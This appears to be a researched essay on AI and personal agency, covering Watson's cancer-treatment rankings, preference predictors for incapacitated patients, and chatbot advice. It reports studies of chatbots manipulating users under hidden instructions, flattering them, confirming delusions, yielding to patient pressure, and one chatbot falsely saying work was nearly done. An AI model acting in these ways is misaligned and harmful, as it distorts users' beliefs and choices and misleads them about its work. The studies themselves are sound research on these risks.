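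Her remedy is value-flexible design, which means building systems that rank options by each patient's own values. An older approach, value-sensitive design, asks designers to consider human values throughout their work, but McDougall thought it had concentrated on values that a whole community shares. One example she drew on was a city-planning simulation that let people with opposed priorities judge the same proposals by their own standards. A value-flexible Watson would let Joseph enter his 60, 20 and 20 before it ranked anything.

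### Di Nucci's reply

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that these fears are exaggerated. He first objects that Watson is machine learning, not AI, and that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening. He may be right about the word, but a ranking by survival would mislead Joseph whatever people called the program.

He also argues that a computer with enough data is better placed than an overworked oncologist to consider individual values. This is very close to McDougall's own remedy, and it does not answer her criticism of the existing ranking. McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

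Di Nucci's best objection is that Watson only gives advice. The doctor and patient still decide, and doctors have always put options to patients in some order. But his later chapter with Jensen and Tupasela complicates this defence. They accept that, because Watson produces a prioritised list by itself, a hospital could use it in many ways, from giving the list very little weight to letting it determine what doctors recommend. Whether Watson only advises therefore depends on what busy doctors do with the list.

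Di Nucci and colleagues also look at studies of how often Watson's recommendations matched oncologists' choices. They matched in 96.4% of lung cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers in India, and in 83% of cases overall in Thailand. The studies counted a case as a match if the oncologists' choice appeared anywhere in the green or amber groups. Some of the mismatches in Thailand arose because local oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States. Even a perfect match would have shown only that Watson's recommendations reflected the oncologists' priorities, which might differ from Joseph's.

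Di Nucci ends by worrying that adding patients' values to the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. The worry about opacity is a good objection to a single blended score. If a doctor saw only "monitoring, 16.0", she could not tell how much of the figure came from evidence and how much from Joseph's values. Showing her the chances and Joseph's points separately, beside the score, would largely solve this problem. The original ranking was not purely medical either, because putting survival first is also a choice of weights.

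### Testing whether treatment fits the patient

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, try to make the dispute more precise by using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which is how well a person reasons towards a choice, and practical autonomy, which is the ability to act on it. They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, since green and red labels could distort Joseph's reasoning, for example. The way Watson produces knowledge, they argue, might affect practical autonomy.

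They also propose testing whether Watson helps or harms by measuring value congruence, or how well people's choices match what they say matters to them. Researchers already use this measure, among others, to judge patient decision aids, such as leaflets and websites that help people choose a treatment. If men like Joseph kept ending up in surgery after their doctors consulted Watson, that would be evidence for McDougall's claim.

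Research on decision aids offers some support for her remedy. *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review and meta-analysis of methods for helping patients work out their priorities, found that multicriteria decision analysis led to choices that matched people's values better than other methods did. This method scores options against several weighted criteria, much as Martin and Joseph did. The methods did not clearly differ in how conflicted people felt about deciding.

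Most of McDougall's argument survives the replies. Nobody in the exchange denies that the best treatment depends partly on the patient's values, and nobody shows that Watson's ranking was free of values. Her claim that it is too late to discuss values once a ranking exists is less certain, because it depends on how strongly the ranking sways people. Anchoring gives some reason to think she is right, but a doctor who knows what the ranking leaves out can correct for it.

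### The values of language models

Watson at least ranked treatments by a measure that doctors could look up, but a language model has no stated measure, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its advice. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas with a language model's help and had doctors review them. Each dilemma offered two reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. The team put each dilemma to 12 language models ten times and to 25 American doctors once.

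They labelled each recommendation by whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) four principles: autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then fitted this equation to the choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Each Δ is option 1's label minus option 2's label on that principle. Each *w* shows how strongly the principle influenced the person's or model's choice. The researchers converted the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

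The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same recommendation. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and was no less consistent where doctors were split. The doctors as a group gave autonomy a 43.7% share. Eight of the models fell within the range of individual doctors, but the other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

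These shares are rough estimates. When other doctors relabelled the cases, mostly the same models remained furthest from the doctors, but the full order of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. The doctors were also volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, and newer models have since been released. The finding about consistency is more robust and arguably more important. A patient who asks another doctor may well get a different view, but one who asks the same model again will usually get the same answer. If a hospital chain adopts a single model, that model's priorities will affect all of the chain's patients.

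Telling the model what the patient wants helps, but perhaps not very much. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, adding patient statements such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. Without these statements, GPT-5.2's advice averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, compared with 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. When the patient stated a preference, every model acknowledged it every time, but the advice shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. It shifted in the expected direction in 62.5% to 100% of the relevant trials.

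This was a pilot with two cases, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice. It also did not establish how much the advice should have changed, since the same treatment may still be best after a patient explains what matters to them. Even so, a model's acknowledgement of a patient's values is poor evidence that those values affected its recommendation. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first did not help. Making it score each treatment against several criteria seemed to help a little, though the gain could have been due to chance.

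A model can also defer too much to the user's preferences. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes tests on 112 cases about the care of older people. By the fifth turn of the conversation, models had switched their advice 14.5% of the time when the patient was neutral and 45.3% of the time when the patient favoured an inferior option. Family carers had almost the same effect.

Together, the two studies suggest that value-flexible design should let patients change the weights but not the probabilities. Joseph may move as many points as he likes from cancer to continence, but the 20% probability should not change, however often he says he would like surgery without incontinence.

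A group of doctors and ethicists has proposed labels that would show a system's priorities before anyone uses it. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* lists saving money and treating aggressively among the priorities a label might show. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, testers would run each system through a library of cases that involve value judgments and record its choices. They might find that it tends to side with most insurers and against most patients. Basu's results suggest that a single label per model would not be enough, because GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 for the heart case and 3.0 for the cancer case.

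### Consent, and what patients should be told

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary permission for a treatment, given with an understanding of its main risks, benefits and alternatives. Shared decision-making also requires asking what the patient wants from treatment. A patient who understood every risk of surgery could give valid consent without ever being asked this.

Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, describe how a clinician and patient should make a decision together. The clinician explains the illness and asks what matters most to the patient before setting out the options with their risks and benefits. The two then compare each option with the patient's values and decide.

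AI can enter at any of these points. A program may have graded the biopsy that the doctor is explaining, and the patient may have discussed their priorities with a chatbot in the waiting room. A fixed ranking of the options causes a particular problem because it applies a set of values before the doctor has asked about the patient's.

Macri and Roberts think doctors should tell patients when they use AI or might use it, and should be open about the unknowns in how it works. The law only partly requires this. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court's *Montgomery* judgment of 2015 requires doctors to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. That case concerned the risks of childbirth, so it does not directly settle whether doctors must disclose their use of AI. A California law in force since 2025 requires clinics to disclose when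 generative AI has written a message to a patient about their health, but exempts messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

One argument against a general duty is that doctors use many tools without listing them, such as the machines that count blood cells, and patients don't expect them to. But people seem to regard AI as different. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey from before chatbots were common in which six in ten people said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI. It also describes a patient who had exchanged friendly messages with "Jennifer" at her clinic, asked to say hello to Jennifer at her next appointment, and learned that Jennifer was a chatbot.

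The case for disclosure is strongest when the software has weighed outcomes on the patient's behalf. In that case, telling him "we used AI" is not enough. Joseph would learn more if his doctor told him that the list puts avoiding the spread of cancer above everything else, and asked whether he would do the same.

### Patients with their own chatbots

Patients increasingly use AI themselves. Campos and colleagues report that patients and their families use language models to prepare for appointments, compare treatments, and make sense of consent forms and letters from insurers. In the fullest example, Hugo Campos, one of the researchers, used chatbots to help his father, who had a severe itchy rash and faced a wait of months for a dermatology appointment. Campos gave several chatbots his father's medical notes, blood results and photographs, and they suggested a link with his father's kidney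 disease. He compared their answers, checked them online and with medical professionals, and drew up a plan of diet, moisturiser and steroid cream. He also had the models translate the plan into Portuguese so that his father could take part in the decision.

The rash improved greatly within ten days. One case cannot show that the chatbots caused the improvement, and few patients have a son so experienced with chatbots. The translation is probably the best evidence about agency, because without it the father might have had to leave the decision to others.

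Allen and colleagues propose building this kind of help into the consent process. The patient first discusses his goals with a doctor, then talks to a clinically tested chatbot at home for as long as he likes. The chatbot writes a report listing his questions and worries, anything he seems not to have understood, and any sign that he is not choosing freely. The doctor reads it, goes over the gaps with him and only then asks for consent. Patients often hold back questions that seem too trivial for a doctor, and may find it easier to ask a chatbot. The risks that doctors mention also vary, even between patients of the same doctor, and a chatbot could make sure that everyone hears the main ones.

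The evidence so far is encouraging but indirect. In Tao and colleagues' trial in western China, patients who had used a chatbot before seeing a specialist found communication easier, but this doesn't show that their treatment better matched their values. Debrabander and Mertes's test would be a natural next step.

A chatbot can also help someone challenge a doctor. If his doctor recommends surgery, Joseph might ask the model what a specialist who favoured monitoring would say, and take the answer to his next appointment. But the tests on older people's care suggest that if he tells the model which answer he is hoping for, it may change its answer to match, leaving him more confident but with no better argument. He would do better to ask for the strongest case against his preference as well.

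### When the patient cannot decide

Suppose Joseph chooses monitoring, and four years later a stroke leaves him unable to understand his options. His PSA is rising, and his wife has to decide for him as his surrogate. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains two standards she might follow. Under substituted judgement, she tries to choose what he would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, she chooses what is best for his overall wellbeing. Written instructions would help, but most people leave none, and those that exist often don't fit the situation.

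*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question, what this person would have decided, and an ethical claim, that others should act on the answer. Surrogates are not very good at answering the factual question. Howard and colleagues report that, in studies using hypothetical scenarios, surrogates correctly predicted whether a relative would accept a treatment 54% to 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful.

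In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would ask many people about their age, sex, religion, education, health and attitudes, and what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes. When someone like Joseph lost the ability to decide, a doctor would enter his details and receive a probability that he would want the treatment.

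Many people dislike the idea of deciding Joseph's care by what other men of his age and religion want. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed a version based on the individual, called P4. They would further train a language model on the person's own writings, such as emails and social media posts. If Joseph had once written to a friend that he would rather die than live in nursing care, the model could take that into account. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the proposal and puts forward a different AI tool.

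### How accurate the predictors are

Until recently, nobody had built a machine-learning predictor of the older, survey-based kind. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents one based on 1,811 Swiss adults who said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer details of people's preferences. All three predicted participants' answers better than their partners did, and the most accurate model was right 70.6% of the time.

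Language models have reached similar figures. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, with answers derived from real people's choices about cancer care. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, which appears to come from the same project, reports an average accuracy of 70.5%. In an experiment that varied the number of sample answers, accuracy rose from 53% with five answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

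NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that participants and an early P4 prototype in Singapore agreed 86.7% of the time. This figure is higher than the others but not directly comparable with them, because agreement depends heavily on how hard the questions are and on whether people see the system's answer before giving their own.

Accuracy can also make a predictor look more personal than it is. Suppose 70% of men like Joseph would want treatment. A program that predicts "treat" for all of them is right 70% of the time, but it has learned nothing about any individual and is wrong about the same 30% every time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) shows that this happens in practice. Researchers had given language models detailed records of real people and asked the models to answer survey questions as those people would. The models reached 89.0% of the accuracy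 with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. Predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%. The surveys were not about medicine, but any claim for a P4 should be tested with the same comparison.

More personal information doesn't automatically solve this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models saw 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a transplant and then predicted others. The examples gave little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples got 82% right when people had to pick a patient, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. This is evidence against showing a model a few examples in its instructions, but weaker evidence against P4, which would retrain the model on far more material.

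Some researchers have tested advice for surrogates instead of predictions. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* covers 50 simulated scenarios in which a model recommended a treatment given a record of the patient's values. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting those values. The model did best with short, free-form descriptions of the patient, roughly what a wife or friend would write.

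### Whether a correct prediction is the patient's choice

The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues that even a future P4 that was right every time would fail to respect autonomy, because autonomy is more than having one's preferences satisfied. The case of a hospital clerk who books the right operation by mistake supports this view, since the patient gets what he wanted without choosing it. Other critics add that respecting someone means understanding the reasons behind his wishes, which requires a person who has known him.

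A guess by Joseph's wife is not his choice either, and nothing anyone does now can be. The hospital has to choose between imperfect substitutes, so accuracy matters a great deal, because an inaccurate surrogate may impose a treatment he would have hated. This answers the charge that P4 is worse than a surrogate because it doesn't choose, but his wife still has an advantage, because she can explain *why* he would refuse and notice when the reason no longer applies. *Patient preference predictors revisited* makes the related complaint that predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the people involved. Joseph might, for example, have made his remark about nursing care in a week when his father was dying in a bad home.

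It therefore seems best to treat a prediction as evidence for the surrogate to weigh. According to NUS Medicine, the Singapore prototype shows which values each recommendation is based on and where they conflict. Joseph's wife could check those values against what she knows of him, which she could not do with a probability alone.

A very accurate predictor might make that harder. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound to follow its predictions, and so lose the freedom to do what they think is best for the patient. It also expresses doubt that P4 would lighten the burden on families. A wife who overrules a machine that is supposed to predict her husband's wishes may feel worse than one who never had a prediction. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026),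 in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest instead using predictions to improve decisions about a patient's best interests, with his likely wishes as one consideration among others.

Joseph could settle much of this before he falls ill by deciding whether a P4 may read his emails, which decisions it may inform, and whether his wife may overrule it. The P4's later predictions would still not be his choices, but using them would carry out a choice he had made.

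## How chatbots influence personal decisions

A chatbot can change what a person wants while she is still deciding, whereas a preference predictor such as P4 estimates what she already wants. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. The woman who asked a chatbot whether to leave her husband is both the decision-maker and the person affected, and no doctor or colleague sees the advice before she acts on it.

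### Persuasion, nudging, manipulation and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Nudging rearranges the options, and coercion removes options by force.

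A chatbot could push the woman towards leaving in any of these ways. It persuades her rationally if it points out that she has described the same broken promise four times. It nudges her if "find a flat" is the first reply it suggests and "find a counsellor" is the fourth. It manipulates her if it says, without evidence, that her friends pity her for staying. Coercion would take more than words. An AI agent that controlled her bank account could refuse to pay the couple's rent, but ordinary chatbots seldom have that kind of power.

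The line between nudging and manipulation is blurred. Like manipulation, the order of a chatbot's suggested replies can influence a user without giving her a reason to choose one. But she can see all the replies and easily pick another. If the app hid the counsellor option two menus down because it took commission from letting agents, many people would call that manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If the woman leaves a miserable marriage because of the chatbot's remark about her friends, the outcome may be good, but the chatbot has still damaged her agency, because she left for a reason it made up. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

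### Manipulation without a manipulator

In an influential account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Michael Klenk disagrees that it must be hidden, and the title of his 2022 paper describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". A mother who says "after all I've done for you" may be manipulating her son even though he can see exactly what she is doing. On Klenk's view, this is manipulation because she wants an effect and doesn't care whether she gets it by showing him good reasons.

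A chatbot that flatters might tell a woman who describes a quarrel with her spouse that she was right and deserves better, even though nobody intended it to break up her marriage. It answers this way because people tended to rate agreeable answers higher, and training on those ratings made such answers more common.

The flattery meets most of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation. Its influence is hidden, because she takes the praise as a judgment of her case and doesn't know that the chatbot might have praised her husband just as warmly. It also works on a weakness, because people believe praise too easily. But the definition uses the word "exploits", which suggests intent, and flattery can work on a weakness without anyone intending it to. On this reading, the chatbot does not manipulate her, but a company would if it knew about the effect and kept it because it brought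 customers back.

Klenk's account fits the case more easily. Training rewarded responses that people approved of, whether or not they had good grounds to approve, which is close to what he means by carelessness. Perhaps only something that can care can be careless, in which case the company is again to blame. His account may also be too broad. A shop owner who plays cheerful music to influence shoppers offers them no reasons, but few shoppers would call this manipulation.

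Much of this disagreement is about who is to blame. The woman's agency depends more on whether the reply gave her information or reasons she could weigh. Flattery can bypass her judgement even if nobody intended it to.

### Giving a chatbot a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues at Google tested deliberate steering in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided money between two fictional investment funds, or said which of two fictional food supplements they preferred.

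About a third of the participants then read cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to persuade them of one side. One version of the instructions told it to use manipulative tactics. The other didn't mention such tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or the chatbot promoted.

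| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. In the investment task, 327 people switched after talking to the manipulative chatbot and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 327 ÷ 175, or 1.87. With the cards, the odds were 153 ÷ 282, or 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4. The ratio was 2.1 for public policy and 1.4 for supplements.

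The effects on what people did were smaller. In the investment task, 62% of people who had talked to the manipulative chatbot staked bonus money on their final strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In the policy task, 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%. Donations to a campaign and spending on a supplement hardly differed between the groups.

These figures measure persuasion of every kind, so some people may have switched because they heard a good argument. The cards were one-sided too, but reading them is less engaging than a conversation, which could explain part of the gap. The two chatbots make a better comparison because they differed mainly in their instructions about tactics. Telling the chatbot to manipulate people made little difference to how many switched on policy or investment, but a clear difference on supplements.

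An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the judge was unreliable in borderline cases, where it agreed with human labels 57% of the time.

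Other research suggests that people respond to reasons, or at least to what look like reasons. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which filling a chatbot's replies with facts did more to change people's minds than tailoring the replies to the individual. This is partly reassuring, but facts selected to support one side can mislead, and a person can't easily notice what a fluent opponent of her view has left out.

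### How agreement changes people's judgement

Even without secret instructions, a chatbot can influence people by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the poster, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

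Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants in both experiments then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

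| Difference made by the sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The figures from people's own conflicts are more realistic, and they are still substantial for one short conversation. But nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have been justified in feeling more in the right. The experiment also compared two chatbots, one of which challenged people more, so it can't show how either group would have felt if they had talked to nobody.

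The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be how they change people's judgement. If the woman's chatbot never brings up how the quarrel looked to her husband, she weighs the reasons carefully but misses the ones on his side.

People also rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. So companies that train models on users' ratings, or want users to return, have a reason to keep the flattery. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reported on the study, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

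### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Experiments show how chatbots can affect people, but not how often they do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of this, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published it in January 2026 with two academic co-authors.

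They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. People can be disempowered in this sense in three ways, each a matter of degree:

1. they hold false beliefs about the world;
2. they make value judgements that do not reflect what they really value; or
3. they act in ways that do not fit their values.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts his beliefs. He might know what the forest is and care about it, but give in to pressure to put economic growth first, which distorts his value judgement. Or he might see and value the forest correctly, but run out of time and send the council an AI-written comment that misstates his position.

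The definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to people in a given situation, not how much power or skill they have. A prisoner can therefore be empowered, and someone with GPS isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Deference counts as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values.

A transcript rarely shows a user's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for a conversation to lead to one of the three distortions. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, "moderate" includes cases where the chatbot endorses a questionable claim, and "severe" includes cases where it confirms a delusion. For actions, "moderate" means the user regularly hands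 over significant decisions, and "severe" means they hand over many decisions in different parts of life. The model also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| | Severe potential | Visible signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
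| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Moderate potential for distortion was much more common than severe potential, and it depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure for software development, which made up about 40% of all use, was below 1%. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking whether to end a marriage. At 100 million conversations a day, even a problem with a rate of 0.076% would occur in 76,000 of them.

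When the potential for false beliefs was severe, Claude often confirmed what users already suspected and less often invented claims outright. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Users who left value judgements to Claude typically asked who was right in a quarrel, and Claude told them that their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". When users left actions to Claude, it often wrote complete messages to partners or dates, sometimes telling users how many hours to wait before sending them.

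Some of those users sent the message and later told Claude they regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs. Some had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages.

Sharma and colleagues also recorded four factors that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a vulnerable state. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. Disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm both generally became more common as each factor became more severe.

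In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher approval than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was well below average where there were signs that a user's judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but above average where the user had come to believe something false. Users with a new false belief feel better informed, so they don't know that something went wrong, as users who regret a message do.

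Among the conversations in the sample that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, in the users, or in which users leave ratings.

The study has limits. Anthropic was studying its own product, and users of other chatbots may differ. An AI did the classifying, and although over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, the scale has only four levels. The study probably undercounts actual harm, since users who regret sending a message may never return to the conversation to say so. However, most of its measures are of the potential for harm, and many people who ask an AI to write a difficult message will read it, agree with it and be glad of the help.

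### Feeling more capable

In interviews, users describe chatbots' influence much more positively. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that Google's research unit Jigsaw ran in 2025 with 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. The participants kept video diaries, and interviewers visited them at home or at work for about two hours. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of being able to shape their lives.

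People felt that AI had helped them in several ways. One man identified a broken door part from a photograph and fixed the door. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were good. A woman called Charmaine (all names are pseudonyms) credited AI with speeding up her career and raising her pay by helping her write emails and prepare for meetings.

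Mistakes did little to discourage people from using chatbots. Rhonda, a small business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her escape a religious cult.

Some of these gains, such as the working door, are plainly real. But Beacock and colleagues warn that others may be illusory, and felt agency can differ from actual agency for several reasons. People may give a chatbot too much credit. Charmaine may have earned her rise through experience she would have gained anyway, and interviews can't separate that from the chatbot's effect. Encouragement may also raise felt agency without raising actual agency. Sheilagh, a musician at the start of her career, said her chatbot kept reminding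 her of her good qualities. That might give her the courage to perform, which would be a real gain, but a sycophantic chatbot would say much the same to a musician with no prospects.

A chatbot's influence can also change over time. Travis was delighted with the help he got in analysing data, but later caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. People can feel more powerful in their own lives without gaining any influence over the institutions around them. Few participants thought AI gave them a say over the labour market or government, and a German actor described feeling powerless about what AI would do to society.

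People whose lives were unstable felt the largest gains in agency. Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Isaac, who had a steady job and had always felt in control of his life, noticed no change. People with little support have more to gain from a chatbot, but they also resemble the vulnerable users in Sharma and colleagues' data and have fewer people to tell them when the chatbot is wrong.

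The two studies point in different directions but don't contradict each other. Beacock and colleagues chose early adopters who used chatbots every day and recorded how they felt. Sharma and colleagues read conversations from ordinary users and looked for what might go wrong. Someone like Angela could appear in both, in the first study as a woman who feels transformed and in the second as a flagged conversation about a partner. To judge which description was more accurate, researchers would need to know whether her beliefs about her partner were true and whether she would still stand by her decision years later.

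### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

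Participants did not seem more careful when more was at stake. Over 60% reported following advice even when acting on it would be hard to reverse or have serious consequences. They were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so the chatbot probably did more than confirm plans they already had. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

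The advice did not make people happier than a chat about hobbies did. Straight after the conversation, people who received the advice had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group, perhaps because they had been thinking about a problem. At the follow-up, the two groups were about the same. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

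The advice may still have been useful, because wellbeing is a crude measure of a decision. Someone who finally sees a doctor about a lump, for example, may feel worse for a while. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a conversation, and participants reported their own behaviour, which they may have exaggerated to please the researchers. It does show that a single conversation can affect what many people say they do in the following weeks. The researchers had installed a filter to block harmful replies, but only 0.09% of the model's messages looked potentially harmful.

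None of these trials measured whether people's choices matched their values, which would be a more relevant outcome for agency. Debrabander and Mertes proposed this test for Watson.

Longer use may affect where people turn for advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship topics with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations in one group, a survey-based profile of the user in another, and no information about the user in the third. Over the five days, people in all three groups felt increasingly close to the AI and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts.

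People in two of the groups also became less comfortable asking other humans, but those whose chatbot had the survey profile did not. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a profile of its user feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a replacement for a friend. No group went without AI, so the drop in comfort might have come from something else, such as spending a week thinking about difficult relationships. If the chatbots did cause it, the drop matters for anyone who accepts Westlund's idea that governing oneself involves answering to other people.

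*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which some people talked with an AI that sought a relationship with them. The AI improved their mood at first, but this benefit faded, and it had no discernible effect, good or bad, on their emotional or social health.

The advice itself can be good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models higher overall than the most popular human answers on Reddit. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research which found that following AI advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, although the AI was weak on some points, such as how to adjust spending after a change in income. But a person who gets better advice from a chatbot than her friends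 would have given her can still decide less for herself if she stops asking why the advice is good.

### Testing whether a chatbot supports its user's agency

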